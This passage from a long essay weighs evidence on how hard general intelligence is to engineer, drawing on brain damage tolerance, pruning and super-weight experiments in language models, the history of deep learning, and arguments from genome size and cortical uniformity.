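Work on bacteria shows that a cell can survive without many of its genes, but that it is hard to work out which ones to remove. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that they had reduced a bacterium's genome from about 900 genes to 473. The cell still grew in the laboratory, though more slowly. Their first minimal genome, designed largely from existing knowledge of what the genes do, had not produced a living cell. They made progress by dividing the genome into eight segments and testing a reduced version of each with the rest intact. Some essential jobs had two genes, and the cell could survive the loss of either one but not both, so each gene looked dispensable when the researchers tested it alone. Such redundancy makes a system tolerant of damage but also harder to simplify.

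Some of the brain's tolerance deals with problems that software doesn't have, such as neurons dying or each brain growing differently. Other problems, such as runaway activity, occur in any medium. Changing one connection to learn something new can disturb what a network's other connections have already learned, and the network's inputs can change as its surroundings do. An engineer will need some remedy for these problems, though not necessarily the one brains use.

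For premise 3, leaving machinery out has a drawback. Removing the brain's regulators makes the system simpler, but it may then tolerate fewer mistakes. An engineer who keeps the regulators has to design them as well.

### Signals and everything else

The best support for premise 3 is Hanson's argument that a brain has to shield its signals from most of its other physical processes. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, he generally expects only a tiny fraction of a brain's physical properties to matter, though he allows for some exceptions because random noise is useful in some kinds of signal processing.

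This would reduce the number of settings an engineer has to get right, which can matter more than how exact each one must be. Suppose 1,000 properties of a neural circuit could plausibly affect how it learns, and each one that matters has to be in the correct half of its range. The engineer would need 1,000 bits of information if all of them matter, but only 10 bits if ten of them do.

Hanson also sets a modest standard of success for emulations. A person with one artificial ear and one natural ear could probably tell them apart, but the artificial ear serves most of the same practical purposes. Similarly, he expects emulations as capable as people on mild drugs to be good enough to replace human workers in most of the economy.

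Lee replied that Hanson had changed his claim. Hanson had previously suggested that someone could scan a brain and run the copy without knowing in any detail how it works, but Lee argued that finding out which signals matter requires that knowledge. Hanson answered that a modeller needs only a decent description of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and that neuroscientists already had good descriptions of some types. He admitted that nobody knows how many signal dimensions the brain has.

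Thompson's first circuit is a counterexample to the general principle. It processed signals and was produced by selection, but temperature and unconnected cells affected it, because they had varied little or not at all while it evolved. A system needs to shield its signals only from properties that vary, and it can exploit any that stay constant.

However, brains evolved in conditions more like those of Thompson's later circuits. Each genome is a new mixture of the parents' genes and has to build a brain in a new body, and that brain has to work through illness, hunger and years of growth. Such varied conditions should lead to the separation Hanson describes, just as they may have helped produce a circuit that a digital simulation could reproduce. Body temperature is one possible exception, because mammals keep it nearly constant and people become confused when it changes by several degrees.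 This sensitivity would be a problem for a physical copy of the brain but hardly for software.

A harder problem is that general intelligence has no fixed relation between inputs and outputs. An ear should respond to the same sound in much the same way every day, but a person should respond differently after learning something. An engineer therefore needs to reproduce both the signals that pass between neurons in a second and the slower ones that change how those neurons will respond next year. The slower signals may include chemical processes inside the cell that a model of its spikes would leave out. Hanson's principle should apply to these processes too, since a learning rule that responded to every irrelevant chemical would learn badly. But artificial ears are no evidence about them, because most learning happens outside the ear.

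Separation also doesn't show how exact the remaining properties must be. A digital computer separates its signals from heat and vibration very well, but one wrong bit in a program can make it crash. Hanson's example of drugs suggests that many of the brain's settings can vary, but genetic disorders that affect learning from birth suggest that some must be more exact.

### From "not necessarily fiddly" to "fairly easy"

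The brain's tolerance supports Ngo's first conclusion, that intelligence "isn't necessarily fiddly to implement". His second conclusion, that tuning will be fairly easy, also depends on how close engineers can get to a working design with a rough idea of the algorithm, and on what they can learn from their failures.

Two equally tolerant designs can take very different numbers of attempts to find. Suppose each has 30 unknown settings, and each setting works in half its range. If performance improves each time another five settings are right together, an engineer needs about 190 attempts on average. If nothing works until all 30 are right, the average is about a billion. A brain built to either design could survive the same disturbances, so the engineer could not tell from its tolerance which case applied.

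Ngo has a separate reason to expect useful feedback, which is that machine-learning systems can improve by very small steps. But *How hard is implementing intelligence?* also says that a field where many choices subtly affect performance is messy, and that crisp conceptual advances are harder to make in it. Steady improvement can also lead to a dead end, as it would have for Thompson's circuits if he had not corrected the score. Ngo could imagine machine learning getting stuck for decades on small improvements to network designs, and he warned that better scores on standard benchmarks don't necessarily indicate long-term potential.

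## Artificial neural networks as a test of the inference

Nobody can rerun evolution to find out how hard brains were to design. Artificial neural networks make a better test because researchers can damage a finished network and measure how well it still works, and engineers have left a record of how hard such networks were to get working.

Most recent experiments use language models, networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nearly all these models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and adds a correction to it.

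### Rounding, pruning and removing layers

Developers usually train a language model with 16 or more bits per weight, then round the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each weight, apart from a scale factor shared by a group of weights, yet large models usually lose little accuracy. Four bits is close to the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues estimated for the rat hippocampus.

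Networks can also keep working after many of their weights are removed, a process called pruning. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers set 30–50% of a model's weights to zero, without retraining it, before performance collapsed. The result depends on the test, however. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues found in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that removing small weights steadily impairs performance on difficult tasks, so these weights aren't simply spare copies.

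Removing whole layers is more drastic. If *x* is the list of numbers that enters a layer, the layer passes on

*x* + *f*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is its correction. When the correction is small, deleting the layer barely changes what the next one receives. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input, removed it and briefly retrained the rest. Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, could lose nearly half of them before its score on a multiple-choice knowledge exam fell to the level of guessing. Models from the Qwen family could lose only about 20%. But removing any layers at all harmed performance on reasoning tasks such as school maths problems.

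Newer work confirms that reasoning is more easily damaged. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed layers from a Llama model, and its score on a set of maths word problems fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining it on the intact model's solutions raised the score to only 51.5%. A Mistral model that had scored 46.1% before pruning recovered to only 11.3%. Removing a single layer sometimes made a model much worse at maths or programming, but usually had little effect on how well it summarised news articles.

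A small amount of damage can have a large effect on long solutions because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step solution 82% of the time, but if its accuracy per step falls to 95%, it completes only 36%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing one or two layers can destroy long chains of reasoning. Compounding is only part of the explanation, since Shrestha and colleagues found that some damaged models failed at sums like (7 + 5) − 6 even when they had to produce only the first token of the answer.

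Some of the tolerance reflects unused capacity. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that computations in the second half of a model's layers depend very little on one another. *Void in Language Models* (2025) discusses one possible cause, a common technique that rescales the numbers entering each layer. This technique keeps training stable but may leave the deeper layers contributing almost nothing. If so, a model tolerates losing these layers because training made poor use of them, and that tolerance is weak evidence about how hard it was to find a design that trains at all.

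### One weight among billions

The same networks can be extremely sensitive to the loss of one particular weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight, which they call a super weight, to zero could increase a model's perplexity a thousandfold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. According to Apple's summary of the research, removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did only slight harm. The super weight produces one enormous number early in the network, which later layers carry forward. Without the super weight, the model assigns far too much probability to common words that carry little meaning.

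Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models and tested them on science questions with four possible answers, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |

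OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, although the model otherwise seems only slightly impaired. A model can still rank four given answers when it can no longer write a sensible sentence.

In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest weights to zero and saw no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues had searched for weights that produce extreme signals, and these need not be the largest. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for critical units instead of critical weights and found a few in each of 21 models, including close relatives of two models in which Subramanian and colleagues had seen no effect.

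One model with 72 billion parameters collapsed when Qin and colleagues silenced three of its 1.1 billion units. When they asked another model for the capital of France, the probability it gave to "Paris" was 74% with one critical unit silenced and 46% with two, but dropped abruptly to 0.0005% with three.

Some designs may avoid the problem. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) tested four mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, and found super weights in only one. Wesel suggested that such models spread influence more evenly because their training penalises heavy reliance on any one subnetwork, but did not test this by training models with and without the penalty.

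Carlson and Doyle's phrase "robust yet fragile" describes these networks well. Ordinary training never deletes a weight, so nothing prevents a network from depending on a single one. Brains lose synapses all the time, so a skill that depended on one synapse would not last long.

### Why nobody could guess a tolerant network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured how much of the space of possible weights behaves like a given trained network. One of their examples was Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Starting from the trained weights, they changed all of them together in a random direction until the model's predictions differed from the original ones by a small fixed amount. They recorded the distance moved, *r*, and repeated this for many directions. For a network with *n* weights,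 the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of *r*ⁿ.

This average is hard to estimate when *n* is in the millions. A direction in which the network tolerates a 1% larger change counts 1.01³¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times as much, a number with about 134,000 digits. Rare directions therefore account for most of the volume, and a random sample nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose used statistics from training to sample directions that allow larger changes more often, then corrected for the uneven sampling. They also factored in how likely each set of weights is under the random distribution used to initialize the network.

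The chance of drawing at random a network that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M has been estimated at about one in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Even if each of 31 million weights could independently take any value in half of its range, the chance of getting them all right would still be one in 10⁹'³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The estimate covers only networks that behave almost exactly like this one, and others might be just as good. Some of these are easy to count. Reordering the units in a layer of 1,000 gives about 10²⁵⁶⁸ networks with the same output, but that is far too few to matter here. Nobody knows how many truly different good networks exist. Scherlis and Belrose also acknowledge that they don't know how accurate their figure is, and their method usually gives an underestimate. Their figure implies odds of about one in 400 billion per weight, which seems much too strict for weights that engineers can round to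 a few bits. Part of the gap may arise because training moves weights far from their usual starting values.

Training nevertheless found this network in about 143,000 steps, because each step used the error to adjust every weight at once. Thompson's circuit on a chip was also an extremely rare design that good feedback made easy to reach.

Random guessing does work when it starts from a trained network. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to all the weights of trained language models. The larger the model, the more often such a change improved its score on a given task, though it usually made the model worse at others. When they generated 5,000 random variants of one model and took a vote among the best few on each answer, the results were competitive with standard methods of further training. Some of the gains came from better-formatted answers. *On Potentiality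 and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) attributes the success to the width of the region of weight space in which a model shows a given behaviour. Random search found improved variants for 17% of the behaviours in the widest quarter of regions and for none in the narrowest quarter.

Gan and Isola compare the same search in an untrained network to looking for a needle in a haystack. A wide tolerant region therefore mostly helps someone already in or near it, such as a person copying a working brain.

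### Choosing architectures and optimisers

The learning machinery of an artificial network consists of its architecture, hyperparameters and optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). Engineers choose this machinery, so it is a better test of implementation difficulty than the weights are.

Quite different architectures can match transformers, so success doesn't depend on one particular design. Transformers compare each token directly with earlier ones, while Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, compresses earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size. Their three-billion-parameter version performed as well as transformers twice its size. Other designs built around a running summary, such as RWKV and xLSTM, have also come close, though such models tend to be worse than transformers at copying exact details from a long text.

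Architecture can still matter a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design from 1997 that also keeps a running summary. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. If the trend continues to the scale of the largest training runs of 2023, the advantage grows to several hundredfold, but this extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

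Most of the smaller choices mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements made to the transformer since 2017, such as better activation functions and normalisation, and found that each typically changed the required computation by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. In their small models, multiplying the separate savings from all the changes since the LSTM gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. As in the simulated lobster circuits, one good choice can partly make up for the lack of another.

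Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Many papers had claimed that a new optimiser could train language models twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimisers with equal care, and none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to 1.1 times. Many of the earlier claims had relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used recipe, correcting only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, made AdamW up to twice as fast.

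Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept any change that clearly helped. For one small model, AdamW needed little more than a doubled warm-up phase and half as many examples per step to reach its best result. Only a few hyperparameters mattered much, and formulas fitted to smaller models predicted good values for the largest. Such feedback makes tuning easy, though they started from settings that other researchers had already found to work.

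Feedback can also mislead. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser that is ahead halfway through training may be behind by the end. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, the simplest optimiser, when each step used more than 128 examples. Researchers had long considered SGD inherently worse for transformers. But a later study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found only a very small gap with the right hyperparameters, so a few bad settings can make a sound method look like a failure for years.

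Very large training runs can become unstable too. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022, the error jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers restarted from a point shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The same data caused no jump when they used it at another point in training, so the data alone wasn't at fault. By 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot could train a model with a trillion parameters without jumps, after adding a rule that limits some of the network's internal scores. Instability was a real problem, but engineers could detect it, restart training and fix it.

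### From 1986 to 2012

The history of deep learning is a longer test. Backpropagation starts with the error at a network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Several people had discovered versions of the method before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Networks trained this way were reading bank cheques by the 1990s, but most researchers in computer vision and speech recognition preferred other methods.

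That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network, later called AlexNet, in a contest to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years, deep networks dominated both fields.

Hinton later blamed the delay on four things: computers were far too slow, labelled datasets were far too small, researchers set the initial weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of activation function. The first two are resource difficulties and the last two are implementation difficulties.

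The shortage of computation was severe. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which two graphics cards made for video games completed in under a week. The Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of 1985, would have needed about eight years at its peak speed of 1.9 billion operations per second.

The data didn't exist either. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, whose creators had collected them from the web and paid large numbers of online workers to check the labels. That would have been impossible in 1986. Even in the early 2000s, one popular set of object photographs had only about 9,000 images, which a network with AlexNet's 60 million parameters could have memorised.

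A unit's activation function turns its total input into its output. Early networks often used an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer. After ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal to at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, so the early layers learn almost nothing unless large weights compensate. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged, so their slope is 1 whenever they are active. In a smaller test, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with these units learned about six times faster than one with an S-shaped function.

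Initial weights have a similar effect. Suppose each unit receives *n* inputs and the random starting weights have variance *v*. In a network of rectified linear units, each layer multiplies the strength of the signal (its mean square) by about

*nv*/2.

The signal keeps its strength only if *v* is close to 2/*n*. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 30-layer network with this value, and it learned. They also tried a variance about half as large, which an earlier formula recommended for other kinds of unit. The signal then became about a billion times weaker by the last layer (2³⁰ is roughly a billion), and the network did not learn at all. This twofold error in one setting is comparable to losing one of two gene copies, which can also be very harmful.

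Two other details, batch normalisation and residual connections, can't explain why success came so late, because researchers introduced their modern forms only in 2015, after AlexNet's success. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It let one image network reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps and made the choice of initial weights matter less, much as the brain's regulators correct a bad starting value. Residual connections, which today's transformers also use, let each layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Without them, a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one even on the training data. With them, He and colleagues could train a network with 152 layers. AlexNet could succeed without either technique because it had only eight layers.

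People who think computation was the main obstacle can point to a 2010 experiment by Dan Cireşan and colleagues. The team trained a plain network on handwritten digits with ordinary backpropagation, an S-shaped activation function and simple random starting weights, much as someone might have done in the 1980s. The differences were a graphics card, several large layers and a continual supply of slightly distorted copies of the training images. The network misclassified only 0.35% of the test digits, a record at the time. This suggests that the older method was good enough for at least one task once it had enough computation and data.

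*AI Generations* (2025) gives the opposite reading, treating the 1950s to the 2010s as an age of algorithmic innovation in which computation and data were secondary. That fits the years before backpropagation better than the years after it. A stronger argument for the importance of details is that many of them took little computation to test. Kunihiko Fukushima had used rectified linear units in 1969, and Sepp Hochreiter had analysed the shrinking error signal in 1991. A researcher with a workstation could have tried better starting weights on a small network long before 2010.

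But slow computers also make tuning slow. A researcher whose training runs last a month can try 12 settings a year, while one whose runs last an hour can try 12 in half a day. A lack of computation therefore indirectly caused some of the delay that seems to be due to bad settings. Neural networks were also unfashionable, partly because other methods did better on small datasets, so fewer people were looking for the right settings.

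Two hypothetical cases each suggest that the details of AlexNet account for perhaps five of the 26 years between 1986 and 2012, and that computation and data account for most of the rest. If researchers in 1986 had known every detail of AlexNet, they would still have lacked the images and computers to train it. They might have succeeded in the mid-2000s, when the web could supply the photographs and a cluster of ordinary machines could do the training. If researchers in 2012 had known only the settings of 1986, they would still have had the computers and data, and Cireşan's result suggests that they would have had some success at once and found better settings within a few years.

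Estimates of efficiency suggest that the details account for a somewhat larger share of progress. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 40% of the earlier gain from hardware, in just over a quarter of the time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's study of fields such as chess and physics simulation, where gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. But a multiplier can't describe the gain from a method when the network would fail to learn without it, however long it trained, as He's 30-layer network did with the wrong starting weights.

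### What tolerance would have predicted in 1989

Researchers knew that trained networks tolerated damage long before they could reliably build good ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla at Bell Labs reported that they could delete half or more of the weights of a network that read handwritten digits without making it less accurate. Deep networks took another 23 years to broadly outperform other methods. Someone who applied the tolerance argument to the 1989 result would have expected them to be fairly easy to build, since the basic algorithm was already known.

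The tolerance argument concerns only implementation difficulty, so the years spent waiting for computers and data should not count against it. But it did not predict the implementation problems. Deleting half the weights of a trained network did no harm, but that does not test premise 2. Halving the variance of the initial weights does test it, and this could stop a deep network from learning.

Networks also tolerated pruning or rounding when nobody had trained them to. This tolerance may therefore be a common by-product of learning with very many weights, whether the system was easy or hard to design. If the same is true of brains, a robust brain is probable under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1.

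Ngo's conclusion has held up better than this argument for it. Tuning did become fairly easy once engineers had a good recipe and enough computation. Several architectures work, careful adjustment of an optimiser rarely changes its speed by more than a factor of two, and searches that vary one setting at a time find good values. Ngo's other reason for optimism, that machine-learning systems usually improve in small, visible steps, explains this better. Those steps were much harder to see when the error signal faded before it reached the early layers.

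## What genome size and brain complexity show

Artificial networks are evidence about one kind of learning system. For evidence about the brain, people often cite two other facts that seem to support opposite conclusions. The human genome is small, which suggests that the brain's design is simple. But the brain is very complex, and neuroscientists can't explain how most of it works, which suggests that nobody will build anything like it soon.

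### How much the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters, so it carries at most two bits, and the whole genome carries at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. If a brain has 150 trillion synapses and each stores the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated, together they store about 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 88,000 gigabytes. That is about 114,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

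These figures are rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter. If each synapse stored only one bit, the ratio would still be about 24,000. The calculation also leaves out which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes another 37 bits. The genome also has to guide the development of the rest of the body, and natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of its sequence.

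The genome has at most 0.00004 bits for each connection, so it can't list the strength of every one. Experience, chance or simple rules that apply to many synapses at once must set the rest. This gives premise 2 some support that doesn't depend on injuries or mutations, because the brain's learning machinery has to work from starting connections that genes didn't specify individually, much as engineers start their networks from random weights.

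A small genome can still produce a brain with a great deal of innate structure, because a short rule such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" can wire up millions of cells. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, pointed out in 2019 that a foal can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. Neither has had time to learn these skills from scratch.

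Genome size limits how long the description of innate structure can be, but not how much that structure can do. In 2024 Zador and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial networks. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, then rebuilt the networks from the compressed description. Some of the rebuilt networks performed nearly as well as the originals before any further training.

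The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to narrow the estimate in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. If half of that concerns the brain, the brain-related difference contains about as much information as 25 million words of English, or 30 copies of the King James Bible. A team of people could perhaps understand that much. Nielsen guessed that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in this difference. But he acknowledged that chimpanzees may already have most of them, in which case an engineer would also need much of the design that the two species share.

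### What the genome leaves out

In 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a conclusion about engineering from this kind of calculation, estimating that the part of the genome that describes the brain comes to about 25 megabytes without its repetitions, or a million lines of code. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, replied that the genome is not a program for a brain. Genes specify molecules and help control when cells make them. A brain develops as billions of cells divide, move and signal to one another, so deriving it from the sequence would require working out how all those molecules behave in living tissue.

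Other writers have added to this objection. *Oversimplification when generalizing from DNA* notes that many genes never produce a protein, and that some produce molecules that regulate other genes. *A framework for parsing heritable information* (2019) points out that a fertilised egg inherits a working arrangement of molecules as well as DNA, and that no cell could copy the genome without it. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, the type of AI system that can produce a detailed picture from a compressed code. On this view, the genome constrains how an embryo organises itself, but the developing tissue does much of the organising.

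The dispute is partly about the language of the description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and this length depends on the machine that runs the program. Let *K*(cell) be the length of the shortest genome from which a human egg could grow a brain, and *K*(computer) the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same brain. Then

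*K*(computer) ≤ *K*(cell) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of a program that simulates the egg and its development. Kurzweil's estimate ignores *c*. The laws of chemistry are short, so *c* may not be very large, but a program that grew a brain atom by atom would need a hopeless amount of computation. A faster program would need shortcuts, and describing those could take much more code.

Myers was right that nobody can work out the brain's design from the genome. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to do so and expected people to learn the design by studying brains. His argument requires only that the design have a fairly short description. The egg's machinery is intricate, but most of it has the same function in a liver cell as in a neuron, so it probably contains little information about how brains learn.

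A more serious problem is that the genome would be about the same size whether general intelligence was simple or complicated. A mouse has nearly as much DNA as a person, and the South American lungfish has about 30 times as much. Genome size depends mainly on how much repetitive DNA has built up. If the crucial part of the brain's design took ten megabytes instead of one, the human genome would hardly be larger. Its size rules out an astronomically long design, but we can't use it to tell whether engineers would need five years or fifty to get a design working.

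### One algorithm or many

People who expect a simple design usually cite both the small genome and the claim that the whole cortex runs much the same learning algorithm. In 2015 the programmer Jacob Cannell contrasted two theories of the mind. According to evolved modularity, which is popular among evolutionary psychologists, natural selection built separate circuits for separate tasks. Cannell favored the theory that the brain is a universal learning machine, which starts with learning rules, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and learns everything else.

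Cannell argued that genes can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but in a human brain they can specify only how the large modules are arranged. The main visual area alone has about 200 million neurons, but a few instructions repeated many times could build it. Besides the rewired ferrets, he cited blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process partly in cortex that normally handles vision.

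Readers objected that each brain area does the same job in nearly everyone, and that damage to one area can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that the visual cortex may become visual simply because signals from the eyes arrive there, and that damage to a trained area destroys what it has learned. This explains the regular layout well, but not why other areas so often fail to learn the lost skill, which they should be able to do if the brain is a universal learner.

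Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, developed the case further in 2025. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that today's language models lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Its design has to fit into the genome alongside the designs for the rest of the body. People invented science, computers and rockets without any change to this design.

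The cortex is more uniform in some respects than in others. Most areas have the same broad classes of neurons and similar connections between their layers, but the fourth layer is thick in the primary visual cortex and barely visible in the motor cortex. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted about 24,000 cells from a visual and a motor area of mouse cortex by which genes were active. Most types of inhibitory neuron appeared in both areas, but most excitatory types appeared in only one.

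Such differences are compatible with a single algorithm, just as the layers of an artificial network can have different widths and still learn by the same rule. If there is a single algorithm, an engineer would have to find one rule and its settings, though there could be many settings. But nobody has shown that the rule is the same everywhere.

Byrnes's readers raised other doubts. One found it incoherent to infer a core simpler than a language model from the brain, which is much messier than a language model. Byrnes can answer that the brain's core has to be simple enough for people to find but doesn't have to be simpler than a transformer. Another reader thought that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world much as a language model does, and that machines instead lack an equivalent of the older structures beneath it. This second objection would weaken Byrnes's case more, because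 those structures are far less uniform than the cortex.

A third reader observed that several rivals to the transformer, such as Mamba, roughly match its performance. If a much better algorithm existed, one of them might have clearly outperformed the transformer. But all of these networks learn by backpropagation from similar text, so they may share a limit that a different approach would not have.

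Nielsen was more cautious than Cannell or Byrnes. He considered the ferret experiments only limited evidence, because their tests of vision were crude. Minsky had taken the opposing view that intelligence comes from a large collection of different processes, citing the brain's hundreds of distinct regions. Nielsen didn't find this convincing, since varied structures can follow from common principles, as the paths of comets and planets follow from gravity. He favoured a simple algorithm mainly because optimists try more things, which is a reason to look for one but not evidence that it exists. He also doubted that anyone would ever write one in under a thousand lines.

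### Short descriptions and hard problems

Even a very short design can be hard to find or understand. Thompson's circuit on a chip took only 1,800 bits to describe, but nobody could have guessed it. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, mentions the busy beaver problem, which is to find the longest time a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. A machine with five states takes fewer than 50 bits to describe, but mathematicians didn't prove until 2024 that the longest run is 47,176,870 steps.

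Byrnes accepts that a simple idea can escape people for a long time. Travellers carried heavy suitcases for decades before wheeled ones became common. His other examples in 2025 included causal inference (working out from data what causes what), which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. He added that many mathematical proofs are elegant in hindsight but were hard to discover.

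Byrnes also expects implementation difficulty to be low. Once an algorithm like the brain's does anything impressive, he thinks it will need perhaps 30 person-years of further work or less to surpass people. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. Backpropagation is a partial counterexample, because deep networks took off only 26 years after it became famous. But most of that delay came from a lack of computation and data, and Byrnes expects the new algorithm to run on a single gaming graphics card. His estimate of implementation difficulty therefore depends on an equally uncertain estimate of resource difficulty.

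### Skills too new for evolution

Sutskever told Patel that people's ability to learn also points to a general principle. People need far less data than artificial networks, and what they learn is more reliable. In vision, hearing and movement, evolution could explain the difference, since animals have depended on these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever thinks that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child of that age has seen little beyond home. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and natural selection has had no time to prepare them for either. He concluded that people may simply have "better machine learning".

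If he is right, an engineer needs one good learning principle instead of a long list of built-in assumptions. But a student who learns algebra quickly is relying on older, inherited abilities, such as language, spatial reasoning and a rough sense of quantity, and on a course that teachers have spent centuries adapting to human brains.

The comparison with machines also depends on how much earlier experience counts as training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post from June 2026, argues that people don't really learn to drive in 30 hours, because they already have almost two decades of general experience. At 16 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has spent about 100,000 hours practicing seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Thirty hours of lessons add 0.03% to that. In a discussion of the post, Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare those lessons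 with the entire training of a self-driving car.

Even over a whole childhood, however, people encounter far less language than AI models do in training. A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, some 150,000 times as many. Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that it isn't clear whether training has come to use data much more efficiently. He thinks recent systems have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data.

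Experiments with video games suggest that people learn more efficiently than programs partly because of prior knowledge. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that its ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked familiar. The rules were unchanged, but people took much longer to finish. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave a program built-in assumptions about objects, agents and goals, and it learned 90 simple games about as efficiently as people did. A fairly ordinary learning method can therefore be very efficient if it starts with the right assumptions. Those assumptions may fit easily into a genome but still take an engineer a long time to identify.

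Sutskever himself gave an example of a small innate part that may be crucial. He had read about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions tell people whether they are doing well before the final result is known. He thinks that emotions are simple compared with what people learn, and that this simplicity lets them work in a world unlike the one they evolved in.

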